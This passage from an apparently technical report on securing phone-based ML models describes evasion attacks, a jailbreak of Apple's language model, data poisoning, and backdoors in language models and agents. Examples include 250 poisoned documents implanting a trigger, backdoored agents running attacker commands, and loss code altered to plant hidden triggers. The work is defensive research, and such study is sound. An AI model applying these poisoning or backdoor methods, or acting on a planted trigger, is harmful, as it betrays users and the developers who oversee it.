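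An authenticated camera can still film a screen. A depth sensor helps detect the screen because it is flat, but helps less against a realistic mask. A bank that wants to stop both kinds of replay therefore needs sensor authentication to stop attackers from injecting recorded images, and depth measurements or a challenge to stop them from presenting recordings to the camera. If the phone has no protected camera path, the bank has to judge the images without proof of where they came from.

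## Defences against evasion

An evasion attack changes the model's input and leaves the model unchanged, so signatures, hash trees and rollback counters do not detect it. The attacker looks for an input that a person would read correctly but the model gets wrong.

### How attackers make evasion inputs

The strongest method uses gradients. A classifier's loss, *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. The gradient of the loss with respect to *x* shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the answer worse. The attacker repeatedly applies

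*x* ← clip(*x* + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)))

Each round moves every colour value by a small step α in the harmful direction. The clip function then pulls back any value that has moved more than a limit ε from the original. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for testing robustness, uses a limit of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 rounds, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

Such small changes work because their effects add up across many values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the model's score changes by 0.01 when any one value goes from 0 to 1, then moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is 96 times the effect of moving one value across its full range.

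An attacker who cannot compute the model's gradients can prepare the input on a similar public model and hope that it also fools the target. If he can query the target, he can also make small changes to the input and keep those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. Estimating the gradient one input value at a time would take about 150,000 queries per round for a 224 × 224 colour image. Practical methods test random combinations of changes and need far fewer queries, but often still thousands.

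An attacker who has the model on a phone can query it offline without limit, compare its file with public models, and often convert it into a form that yields gradients. Zhou and colleagues, who built the conversion system REOM, compared gradient attacks with attacks prepared on a similar model. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each attack made the model misclassify, across nine on-device models. The size of a change to an image is its ℓ₂ length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

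| Size of the change | Attack prepared on a similar model | Attack using REOM's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–4.56% | 0.60–89.03% |
| 1.0 | 1.96–41.40% | 96.27–100% |

The paper's best-known comparison, an increase from 10.23 to 89.03 percent with a change one hundredth the size, comes from the most vulnerable of the nine models. Four of the nine resisted almost completely when the change was the smaller size, but none did at the larger size. The attacks could also force a particular wrong label on 72 to almost 100 percent of the images, compared with at most 11 percent for attacks prepared on a similar model.

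Huang and colleagues stress that the attacker still has to get the altered input to the victim's model. If the victim takes the photograph, the attacker must alter the physical object in a way that still fools the model when the angle and lighting change.

### Earlier attacks on Android apps

Before REOM, researchers mostly relied on similar public models. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, used this method to fool all ten Android apps they tested. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, then adapted the public model to each target. Their attack had four steps:

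1. They extracted the app's model and compared its layers with those of models on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. If the structures were at least 80 percent similar, they treated the public model as the app model's origin.
2. They compared the weights to find out which layers the developer had retrained.
3. They retrained the public model in the same way to recognise one target category, such as stop signs.
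4. They used the gradients of this new model to prepare altered images for the app.

Researchers collected 63,112 apps and found TFLite models in 394. Most of these apps used only Google's standard vision models. In 53 apps, the developers had fine-tuned a public model, and the researchers successfully attacked 38 of these, or 71.7 percent. This success rate therefore applies to apps that suited the method, not to Android apps in general. The attacks failed when the app had no file of category names or the researchers could not find enough training images, for example of prostate cancer.

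The attack's success also varied between the apps described in detail. A skin-cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered melanoma images, a traffic app 38 of 50 altered stop signs, and an app that reads banknotes to blind users 28 of 50 altered notes. An app with an unusual model was safer because this attack relies on a similar public model, but REOM has weakened that protection by working without one.

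### Invisible characters and Apple's message filters

Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's system models with altered text, images and numerical data. Their simplest attack inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, between the letters of a text message. The message looks the same, but the model receives a different sequence.

One filter sorts Indian English messages into promotional and transactional. It classified all 20 of the researchers' unaltered test messages correctly, but changed its answer on 13 after they inserted the characters. Replacing every Latin letter that has a Cyrillic lookalike changed half of the answers. The attack needed no gradients or knowledge of the filter's weights.

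Apple's second filter, which sorts transactional messages into narrower groups, did not make up for the first one's errors. Its label changed for 10 of the 20 messages, including five of the seven that the first filter still classified correctly. Only two messages kept their original labels from both filters.

Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often the attack would work in practice, and they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 41 and 85 percent. The set also appears to contain ten promotional and ten transactional messages. If so, at least three of the 13 changes must have been from transactional to promotional, which would not help a spammer. The researchers recorded only the filter's labels, not which messages reached an inbox.

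The US-English filter changed its answer on 14 of 20 messages, but this result is less certain because the researchers could not find the software that converts text into numbers for this model and used a substitute. They treat the figure as an approximate upper bound for Apple's actual filter.

A criminal may not need an evasion attack. The filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered, handwritten phishing messages as transactional. Apple appears to have designed the filters to recognise advertising rather than fraud.

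The same study reports that some models changed all their answers under attack, but these results come mostly from extreme inputs, such as those in which every number is replaced with zero. An attacker who can only send a message usually cannot supply such inputs.

Apple's language model has also proved vulnerable to crafted text. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports an attack that bypassed the model's safeguards in 76 of 100 tests. Apple has since hardened those safeguards in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

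### Cleaning and checking the input

Input normalisation converts different versions of the same content into one standard form before it reaches the model. For text messages, the phone can delete zero-width characters from the copy it gives to the filter. Messages without these characters are unchanged, so the filter gives the same answer as before. Agyemang and colleagues recommend this defence but did not test it.

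The phone should not delete the characters from the message it displays. Hindi and other Indian languages use some of them to control how letters join, and some emoji use one to connect several symbols. Deleting them from the filter's copy could still change the meaning of an honest message in rare cases, so the developer should train and test the filter on text with the characters removed.

To catch lookalike letters, it is better to flag words that mix alphabets, using Unicode's published list of confusable characters. Unicode's standard compatibility conversion does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because both are legitimate letters, and converting all such letters would garble messages in Russian.

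Normalisation is much weaker for images. A phone can round the colours, blur the picture or compress it, which removes some of an attacker's small changes. But many slightly different images are legitimate, so there is no single correct form to restore. An attacker who has the app's code can also include the cleaning step in his calculations and search for changes that survive it. Rounding has no useful gradient, but he can substitute a smooth function that approximates it.

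A detector instead tries to recognise altered inputs and reject them. It also rejects some unaltered inputs. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of photographs, someone who scans 1,000 old pictures will see about ten false alarms. As with a cleaning step, an attacker can copy a detector on the phone and prepare inputs that fool both the detector and the model.

Huang and Chen suggest having several models, based on different public ones, vote on the answer. This hinders an attacker who has imitated only one of them, but someone who can calculate gradients for all the models can still attack the combined vote. Every extra model also adds to the app's size and running time.

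### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the model to evasion inputs while it is learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here E is the average over training examples, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the size of the change. The training program cannot find the exact maximum for a large network, so it approximates it with an inner loop:

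1. Take a batch of examples with their correct labels, and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every input value by a step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or outside the valid colour range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically about ten times.
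6. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, using the original labels.

With ten repetitions, each weight update needs about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one. The developer does this extra computation in the data centre. The phone runs an ordinary model and does no extra work unless the developer chose a larger network.

Adversarial training is much better than no defence. In 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, included an undefended network that correctly classified 94.78 percent of the small images in CIFAR-10, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network published in 2018 classified 44.04 percent correctly under attack. Stronger attacks had reduced four other defences on the same list to less than 2 percent.

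*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model in each test and the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all defended models in that test. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
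|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

Bunzel measured each defended model's loss against an undefended model of the same design where possible, but had to use a related design for about half of the models. Counting only exact matches changes the range of average losses from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0.

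The robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The four most robust models all use MeanSparse, which removes small variations inside the network and can interfere with the gradient calculations that attacks use. RobustBench now reports that a stronger attack, which replaces MeanSparse's steps with smooth approximations, reduced the CIFAR-100 model's result from 44.78 to 42.25 percent. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later methods may do better.

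Even a model with 75 percent robust accuracy misclassifies one attacked image in four. If a bank lets an attacker try again with another photograph, he needs only one success. The training also covers only the kind of change the developer chose. A model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign. Auto-ART therefore measures changes in several ways to find failures that a single measure would miss.

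### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, unlike adversarial training, gives a mathematical guarantee. The phone makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on them and returns the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ. If the leading label has a probability of at least *p*₁ and every other label has a probability of at most *p*₂, then no change with an ℓ₂ length below

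*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the result. Here *R* is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For example, if σ is 0.25, *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. The answer is then certain to stay the same if an attacker changes one colour value by less than 0.32, almost a third of its range. If he spreads a change of the same length evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the guarantee covers a shift of only about 0.0008 in each value, or a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

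The phone has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which takes time. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, then with 99.9 percent confidence *p*₁ is only known to be at least 93.3 percent, which gives a radius of 0.38. A thousand unanimous copies raise the radius to 0.62. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per image, 100 copies take about 1 second and 1,000 take about 10 seconds. Those delays may be acceptable for a single identity check, but they are too long for a camera that has to recognise traffic signs continuously.

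More noise can increase the radius but also hides detail needed for accurate classification. The developer usually has to train the model on noisy images to keep accuracy acceptable. A phone could use fewer copies and return the most common label without calculating a radius, but the user would then have no guarantee for that image.

### Costs on a phone and the effect of compression

The accuracy losses given below for adversarial training come from Bunzel's comparison. The other drawbacks follow from how each defence works and were not measured on phones.

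| Defence | Extra time per input | Extra memory | Effect on honest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text | One pass through the message | Almost none | Rare errors if a deleted character mattered |
| Detector | Usually one run of a second model | The second model's weights | False alarms |
| Adversarial training | None for the same network | None for the same network | Average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points of accuracy |
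| Randomised smoothing | Often hundreds of runs | No extra weights, but more working memory if copies run together | Lower accuracy as noise increases |

Cleaning text may also save time. Apple's Indian-English filter took 31.1 milliseconds to classify one phishing message and 52.0 milliseconds after Agyemang and colleagues inserted zero-width characters into it. They used a virtual iPhone, so times on a real one may differ.

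For adversarial training, the condition "for the same network" matters because the most robust networks are far too large for many apps. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, has roughly 366 million weights by a count of its layers. At 8 bits per weight, it would take up about 366 MB just to sort tiny pictures into ten categories. MobileNetV1, from a family that Huang and Chen often found in apps, has about 4 million weights. On RobustBench's 2020 list, a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, reached 43.21 percent robust accuracy. Newer training methods would probably improve on that, but a phone-sized network is unlikely to reach 75 percent.

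Compression can make a model less robust to evasion without reducing its accuracy on normal images, so ordinary tests can miss the loss. Quantisation slightly moves the boundaries between the model's categories. Few normal images lie close enough to a boundary for the shift to change how they are classified, but an attacker deliberately pushes images towards one.

Quantisation can make a model look more robust than it is, because rounding interferes with gradient calculations. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing their attacks on full-precision conversions of phone models and then testing them on the originals. The attacks' high success rates suggest that low precision alone offers little protection.

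Pruning, which removes weights, does not necessarily destroy robustness. On RobustBench's 2020 list, a network from HYDRA, a method for pruning robust networks, had 57.14 percent robust accuracy, while another network of the same design had 59.53 percent. This is weak evidence, because the list does not show how many weights the HYDRA network had lost.

Developers should test attacks on the exact file they intend to ship, not only on the version they trained. If they use randomised smoothing, they should also calculate its radius from that file. The proof works for any model, including a quantised one, but a radius calculated from the full-precision version does not cover the quantised version.

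### Protection added before or after training

A developer can add input filters to an app years after the model was trained, replace them when attackers find a way around them, and test them without knowing how the model was trained. Randomised smoothing partly shares this advantage, since the developer can calculate the certified radii from the finished model. If the training with added noise went wrong, the radii will usually be small.

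Adversarial training makes a model robust during the training run. The protection depends on whether the training program used the intended limit on changes to each image, took enough steps in the inner loop that searches for adversarial examples, and kept the correct labels. This robustness is spread across the model's weights, so there is no separate component to inspect afterwards. An intruder who weakened the inner loop could even improve the model's accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who relies on adversarial training also has to protect the training run.

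## Defences against poisoned training data

Training examples are usually the easiest part of a training run for an outsider to reach, because developers collect them from public web pages, contractors and users. An attacker can compromise a model by adding, changing or removing examples, without access to the developer's computers. The developer then signs the compromised model as usual, so phones accept it. Attacks that leave the data clean, and backdoors added to a finished model, require other defences.

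### Three goals of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes poisoning attacks by their goal in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2:

- Availability poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on most inputs, for example by giving many training examples the wrong label. It may take a large share of the data, and developers can usually detect it because the model does badly on ordinary tests.
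- Targeted poisoning changes the answer for one input or a few, such as photographs of a particular person. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include those inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary tests miss this too, unless they happen to include the trigger.

Attackers cannot always choose the labels. Someone who submits a program to a malware database, for instance, does not decide whether antivirus software labels it malicious. Clean-label poisoning doesn't require control of the labels because it changes only the examples. It typically takes more poisoned examples than attacks that also change labels, but NIST considers it more realistic.

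Attackers have already tried poisoning outside the laboratory. NIST describes several large efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails hoping the filter would learn from them. A phone's message filter would face the same risk if its developer retrained it on messages that users receive or report.

Adding clean data dilutes availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares *r* of corrupted text. They measured the relative rise in perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts clean text, and found that it roughly followed

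rise ≈ *C* *r*ᵃ

The constants *C* and *a* varied with model size and training length. If *a* were 1, adding enough clean text to cut the corrupted share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth.

### How many documents implant a backdoor

Diluting poisoned data with more clean text did not protect models against a simple backdoor in the largest published experiment of this kind, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens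 per parameter.

Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Three runs for each combination of settings produced 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200, above the increase of 50 that the researchers associated with a successful attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

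Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is how most app developers would adapt a model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

These results matter for phones because many phone language models are within the range of sizes tested. But Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

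Later work has tested parts of the result but has not directly repeated the pretraining experiment. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, although its more complex backdoor needed at least 750. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the number fixed, success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which examples were chosen.

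In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether backdoors survive later training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, an ordinary type of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

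| Model size | Success with the rare string | Success with the ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so these results do not show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

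They also tried the rare string with much less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8 percent. Therefore, 250 documents should not be treated as a general threshold. The number needed may be much higher for a complex behaviour, or lower if the examples are well chosen.

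### Provenance records and dataset hashes

A provenance record shows where each training example came from and whether it has changed since the developer approved it. The process has four steps:

1. When someone collects an example, they record its source, the date and a hash of its contents.
2. The developer reviews the collection and signs the list of records.
3. Before training, a program hashes each example again and rejects any that does not match.
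4. The developer keeps the list after training. If a backdoor later comes to light, investigators can trace it to its source and remove other material from there.

Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. In a split-view attack, the attacker takes control of some of those addresses, for example by buying expired domain names, and replaces the images after the dataset's creators have reviewed them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Checking images against hashes recorded at the time of review exposes every replacement, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed.

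An attacker can evade the hash checks by planting the material before anyone records the hashes. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists this as frontrunning. For example, an attacker could edit a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled copy, so that the copy preserves the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens with this kind of attack.

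Attackers can also plant poisoned text in public comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets them place text on many websites they do not own, and presents a way to estimate how much of it survives crawling and filtering. A provenance record would correctly name the respectable website, even though the poisoned text came from an anonymous visitor. Developers can reduce this risk by preferring trusted sources and excluding comments, but they lose some useful text.

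### Filtering suspicious examples

Outlier filters look for examples that differ from others with the same label. One such filter, Activation Clustering, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. A program runs each training example through the model and records the values in one of its later layers.
3. For each label, the program divides the examples into groups with similar values. Stop signs that the model recognises by their shape may form one group, and images that it calls stop signs because of a trigger may form another.
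4. The developer inspects or removes the suspicious group and trains a new model on the rest.

NIST reports that outlier detection of this type has worked for image classifiers, especially when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. But two outlier filters, Activation Clustering and spectral signatures, failed against an attack by Severi and colleagues on malware classifiers. They built small triggers using tools for explaining a model's decisions, and they left the labels correct.

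A data filter can estimate each example's influence on the model. The Reject On Negative Impact method adds one training example at a time and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. This can catch examples that make a spam filter worse, but it is a poor test for backdoors, which can leave accuracy unchanged. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

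Retraining the model for every example would also take far too long with a large dataset. Influence functions avoid this by using gradients to estimate how removing an example would change a particular answer. They are most useful for finding which examples caused a wrong answer that someone has already discovered. But poisoned examples can reinforce one another, and Muhamed and colleagues found that scores for individual examples miss these joint effects.

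The main difficulty in filtering a language model's training data is that the filter has to catch almost every poisoned document. If it removes 99 percent of them, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 into the training set. False alarms matter less, because developers can discard many clean web pages without much loss. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format.

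No filter can identify every backdoor without assuming something about what backdoors look like. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are otherwise indistinguishable from natural features. For example, a model may learn to recognise a make of car by its badge, which resembles learning a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so an attacker could try to evade it with a weaker backdoor.

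### Limiting each example's effect

Differential privacy is a training method designed to hide whether any particular person's record was in the data. It also limits poisoning, because a model that hardly depends on any one example cannot learn much from one poisoned example. The usual procedure has four steps, which the program repeats throughout training:

1. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in a batch.
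2. It shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length.
3. It adds the gradients together with random noise.
4. It updates the weights using the noisy total.

In its simplest form, the guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one added or removed example. For any set *S* of possible trained models,

P(model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(model from *D*′ is in *S*)

Here ε is the privacy parameter, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If the datasets differ by *k* examples, the factor becomes *e*^(*k*ε).

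Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on clean data has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that makes the mistake the attacker wants. Ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most *e*¹ × 1 percent, or about 2.7 percent. With 250 poisoned examples the factor is *e*²⁵, or about 70 billion, so the limit exceeds 100 percent and the guarantee rules nothing out. An attacker can therefore overcome the guarantee by adding more examples, though the attack may still fail in practice. The noise also tends to reduce accuracy, as NIST points out, and a small ε requires a lot of noise.

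### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the effect of each example by letting it influence only one of many classifiers. With 50 classifiers, the method works like this:

1. A program calculates a number from each training example and uses the remainder after division by 50 to assign the example to one of 50 parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
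2. The program sorts the examples in each part into a fixed order.
3. It trains one classifier on each part with a fixed random seed, so the same part always produces the same classifier.
4. To classify a new input, all 50 classifiers vote. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Inserting or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, which reduces the gap between them by two votes.

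Let the winning class *c* have *n* votes and a rival *c*′ have *n*′. Let *t* be 1 if the rival has the lower class number, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The winner stays ahead after ρ changes if

*n* − ρ ≥ *n*′ + ρ + *t*

Rearranging this gives the largest number of changes that cannot alter the result:

ρ = ⌊(*n* − *n*′ − *t*)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the certificate is the smallest value of ρ for any of them.

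Suppose 36 classifiers vote for "stop sign", 9 for "speed limit" and the other 5 for other classes. If "stop sign" wins ties, ρ is 27/2, rounded down to 13. If "speed limit" wins ties, ρ is 26/2, which is also 13. After 13 changes, "stop sign" still leads by 23 votes to 22 in the worst case, but a fourteenth change could make it 22 to 23.

The tie rule does matter if the vote is 36 to 10, because thirteen changes could produce a tie at 23 votes each. The certificate is 13 if "stop sign" wins ties and 12 otherwise.

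Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in a different part. A certificate of 13 therefore covers only six altered examples.

A developer can calculate the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If that data differs from the clean dataset by at most 13 insertions or removals, training on the clean dataset would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because classifiers trained on clean data also make mistakes. The guarantee also applies to an input with a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on the clean model, because an attack that works there is evasion and needs no poisoned data.

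The table shows the accuracy Levine and Feizi measured and the number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy | Changes covered for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
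| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates, but each classifier then has fewer examples to learn from. Fewer examples are enough for handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the typical certificate. If an attacker can change only the labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the training images without their labels. A variant that does this reached 90.33 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts and, for half of the test images, tolerated 124 changed training labels.

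The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a guarantee against 250 inserted examples would need at least 500 classifiers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the original certificates by using each example to train several classifiers. Large further gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in its title is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

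The certificate guarantees a prediction against a limited number of poisoned images, so an attacker must insert more than that number to change it. Levine and Feizi assign images to parts of the training set by adding up their pixel values, so an attacker who knows this can adjust a few pixels to place each poisoned image in a different part. Each image would still have to change the vote of the classifier trained on its part. Real attacks would probably need several images per part, which makes the certificate a cautious estimate of how many poisoned images the defence can withstand.

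The method takes a lot of storage and computation on a phone, which has to store and run all the classifiers. Fifty copies of a network with 4 million weights would take up about 200 MB at 8 bits per weight and need 50 times the computation of a single copy. A developer could train one small model to imitate the vote, but the certificate would not cover that model's answers.

### Looking for backdoors after training

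Trigger reconstruction searches the finished model for a small change that would make it give the same wrong answer to many different inputs. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, tests each label *y* in turn by looking for a pattern *p* and a mask *m* that minimise

average of *L*(θ, (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*, *y*) + λ|*m*|

The mask determines which pixels of the image *x* the pattern replaces. The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the label *y*, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises large masks. A pattern must normally cover a large area to make the model label most images "speed limit". If a few pixels are enough for one label, the developer has probably found a backdoor.

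With language models, the developer has to search for strings of text instead of testing a short list of labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examined triggers of up to ten strings, all of which must be present. For moderately complex triggers, someone with access to the weights could search for strings that made the attacker's response likely, which helped recover the condition. Someone using this search on an unfamiliar model would first have to guess the harmful response.

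Attackers can weaken these tests by avoiding a fixed trigger. NIST notes that most methods assume one, while newer triggers change with the input or depend on its meaning. The file-path trigger used by Hu and colleagues also worked on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. In a 4-billion-parameter model, after the first stage of assistant training, the trigger succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts with new paths and 92.2 percent of prompts with paths from those documents. Finding one suspicious path would not reveal the whole trigger.

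The timing of the test also matters. Hu and colleagues saw little sign of the backdoor immediately after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests it would receive. The backdoor appeared once the model had learned that format from clean examples. Quantisation can also activate a dormant backdoor, as described earlier.

A developer who suspects a backdoor can remove some weights or train the model further on clean examples, but neither is certain to work. Two more stages of clean training left the success rate of the file-path backdoor almost unchanged, at 92.7 percent. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by restricting the commands it can run or asking the user to confirm risky ones. On a phone, such checks could stop a backdoored assistant from sending a payment, but they would not correct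 a classifier that misreads a sign.

### Assuming the training code runs as written

The defences that act before or during training all depend on the training code running as written. Altered code could check the hashes of an approved dataset and then train on another, keep examples that a filter had rejected, or leave out the noise that differential privacy requires. In Deep Partition Aggregation, it could add the same poisoned example to all 50 parts. That one example might then change every vote, but the formula would still give a certificate of 13.

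Tests on the finished model depend less on this assumption because they examine the weights directly. But an attacker who controls the training code has more ways to hide a trigger than one who can only supply examples, so a test that finds ordinary poisoning may miss that attacker's trigger.

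## Protecting the training process itself

An intruder who controls the training process can plant a backdoor or remove a defence without changing any training example. They can instead alter the training code, the order of the examples, the starting weights, a saved checkpoint or the software that converts the finished model for phones. A developer who audits the data would still find every hash and label correct. Huang and colleagues describe four families of defence for phone models, but all four protect the finished model, so they do not prevent these attacks.

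### Altered loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by altering the code that calculates the loss during training. For each batch of examples, their code does the following:

1. It calculates the normal loss, ℓ₁.
2. It copies the batch, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label.
3. It calculates the loss on the copies, ℓ₂.
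4. It returns α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂ in place of the normal loss.

The rest of the program then updates the weights as usual, and the model learns both tasks. The attack is "blind" because the attacker only contributes code, for example to an open-source library, and never sees the data, the training run or the model. Since the attacker therefore cannot choose α₁ and α₂ in advance, the code computes them during training as the non-negative values that sum to 1 and give the shortest combined gradient.

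An image model trained from scratch this way had the same accuracy on ordinary images as a clean one, 65.3 percent, and labelled 99 percent of images containing the trigger as "hen". In another test, the trigger was a single pixel, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 69.1 to 68.9 percent. A model that counted faces learned to identify four particular people with 62 percent accuracy when the trigger was present. The attacker can also add a third term to the loss so that the model learns to pass backdoor detectors such as Neural Cleanse.

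A data audit would not find the attack, because the poisoned copies exist only briefly in memory. Someone reading the code carefully could find it, but automated tests might not. In the three popular machine-learning libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The extra calculations take time and memory, but the attacker can limit them to a tenth of the batches or to the end of training, and few developers know precisely how long a clean run should take.

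### Genuine examples in a chosen order

The order of the examples matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway towards 1, and example B moves it halfway towards −1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Training programs normally shuffle the examples so that such effects average out.

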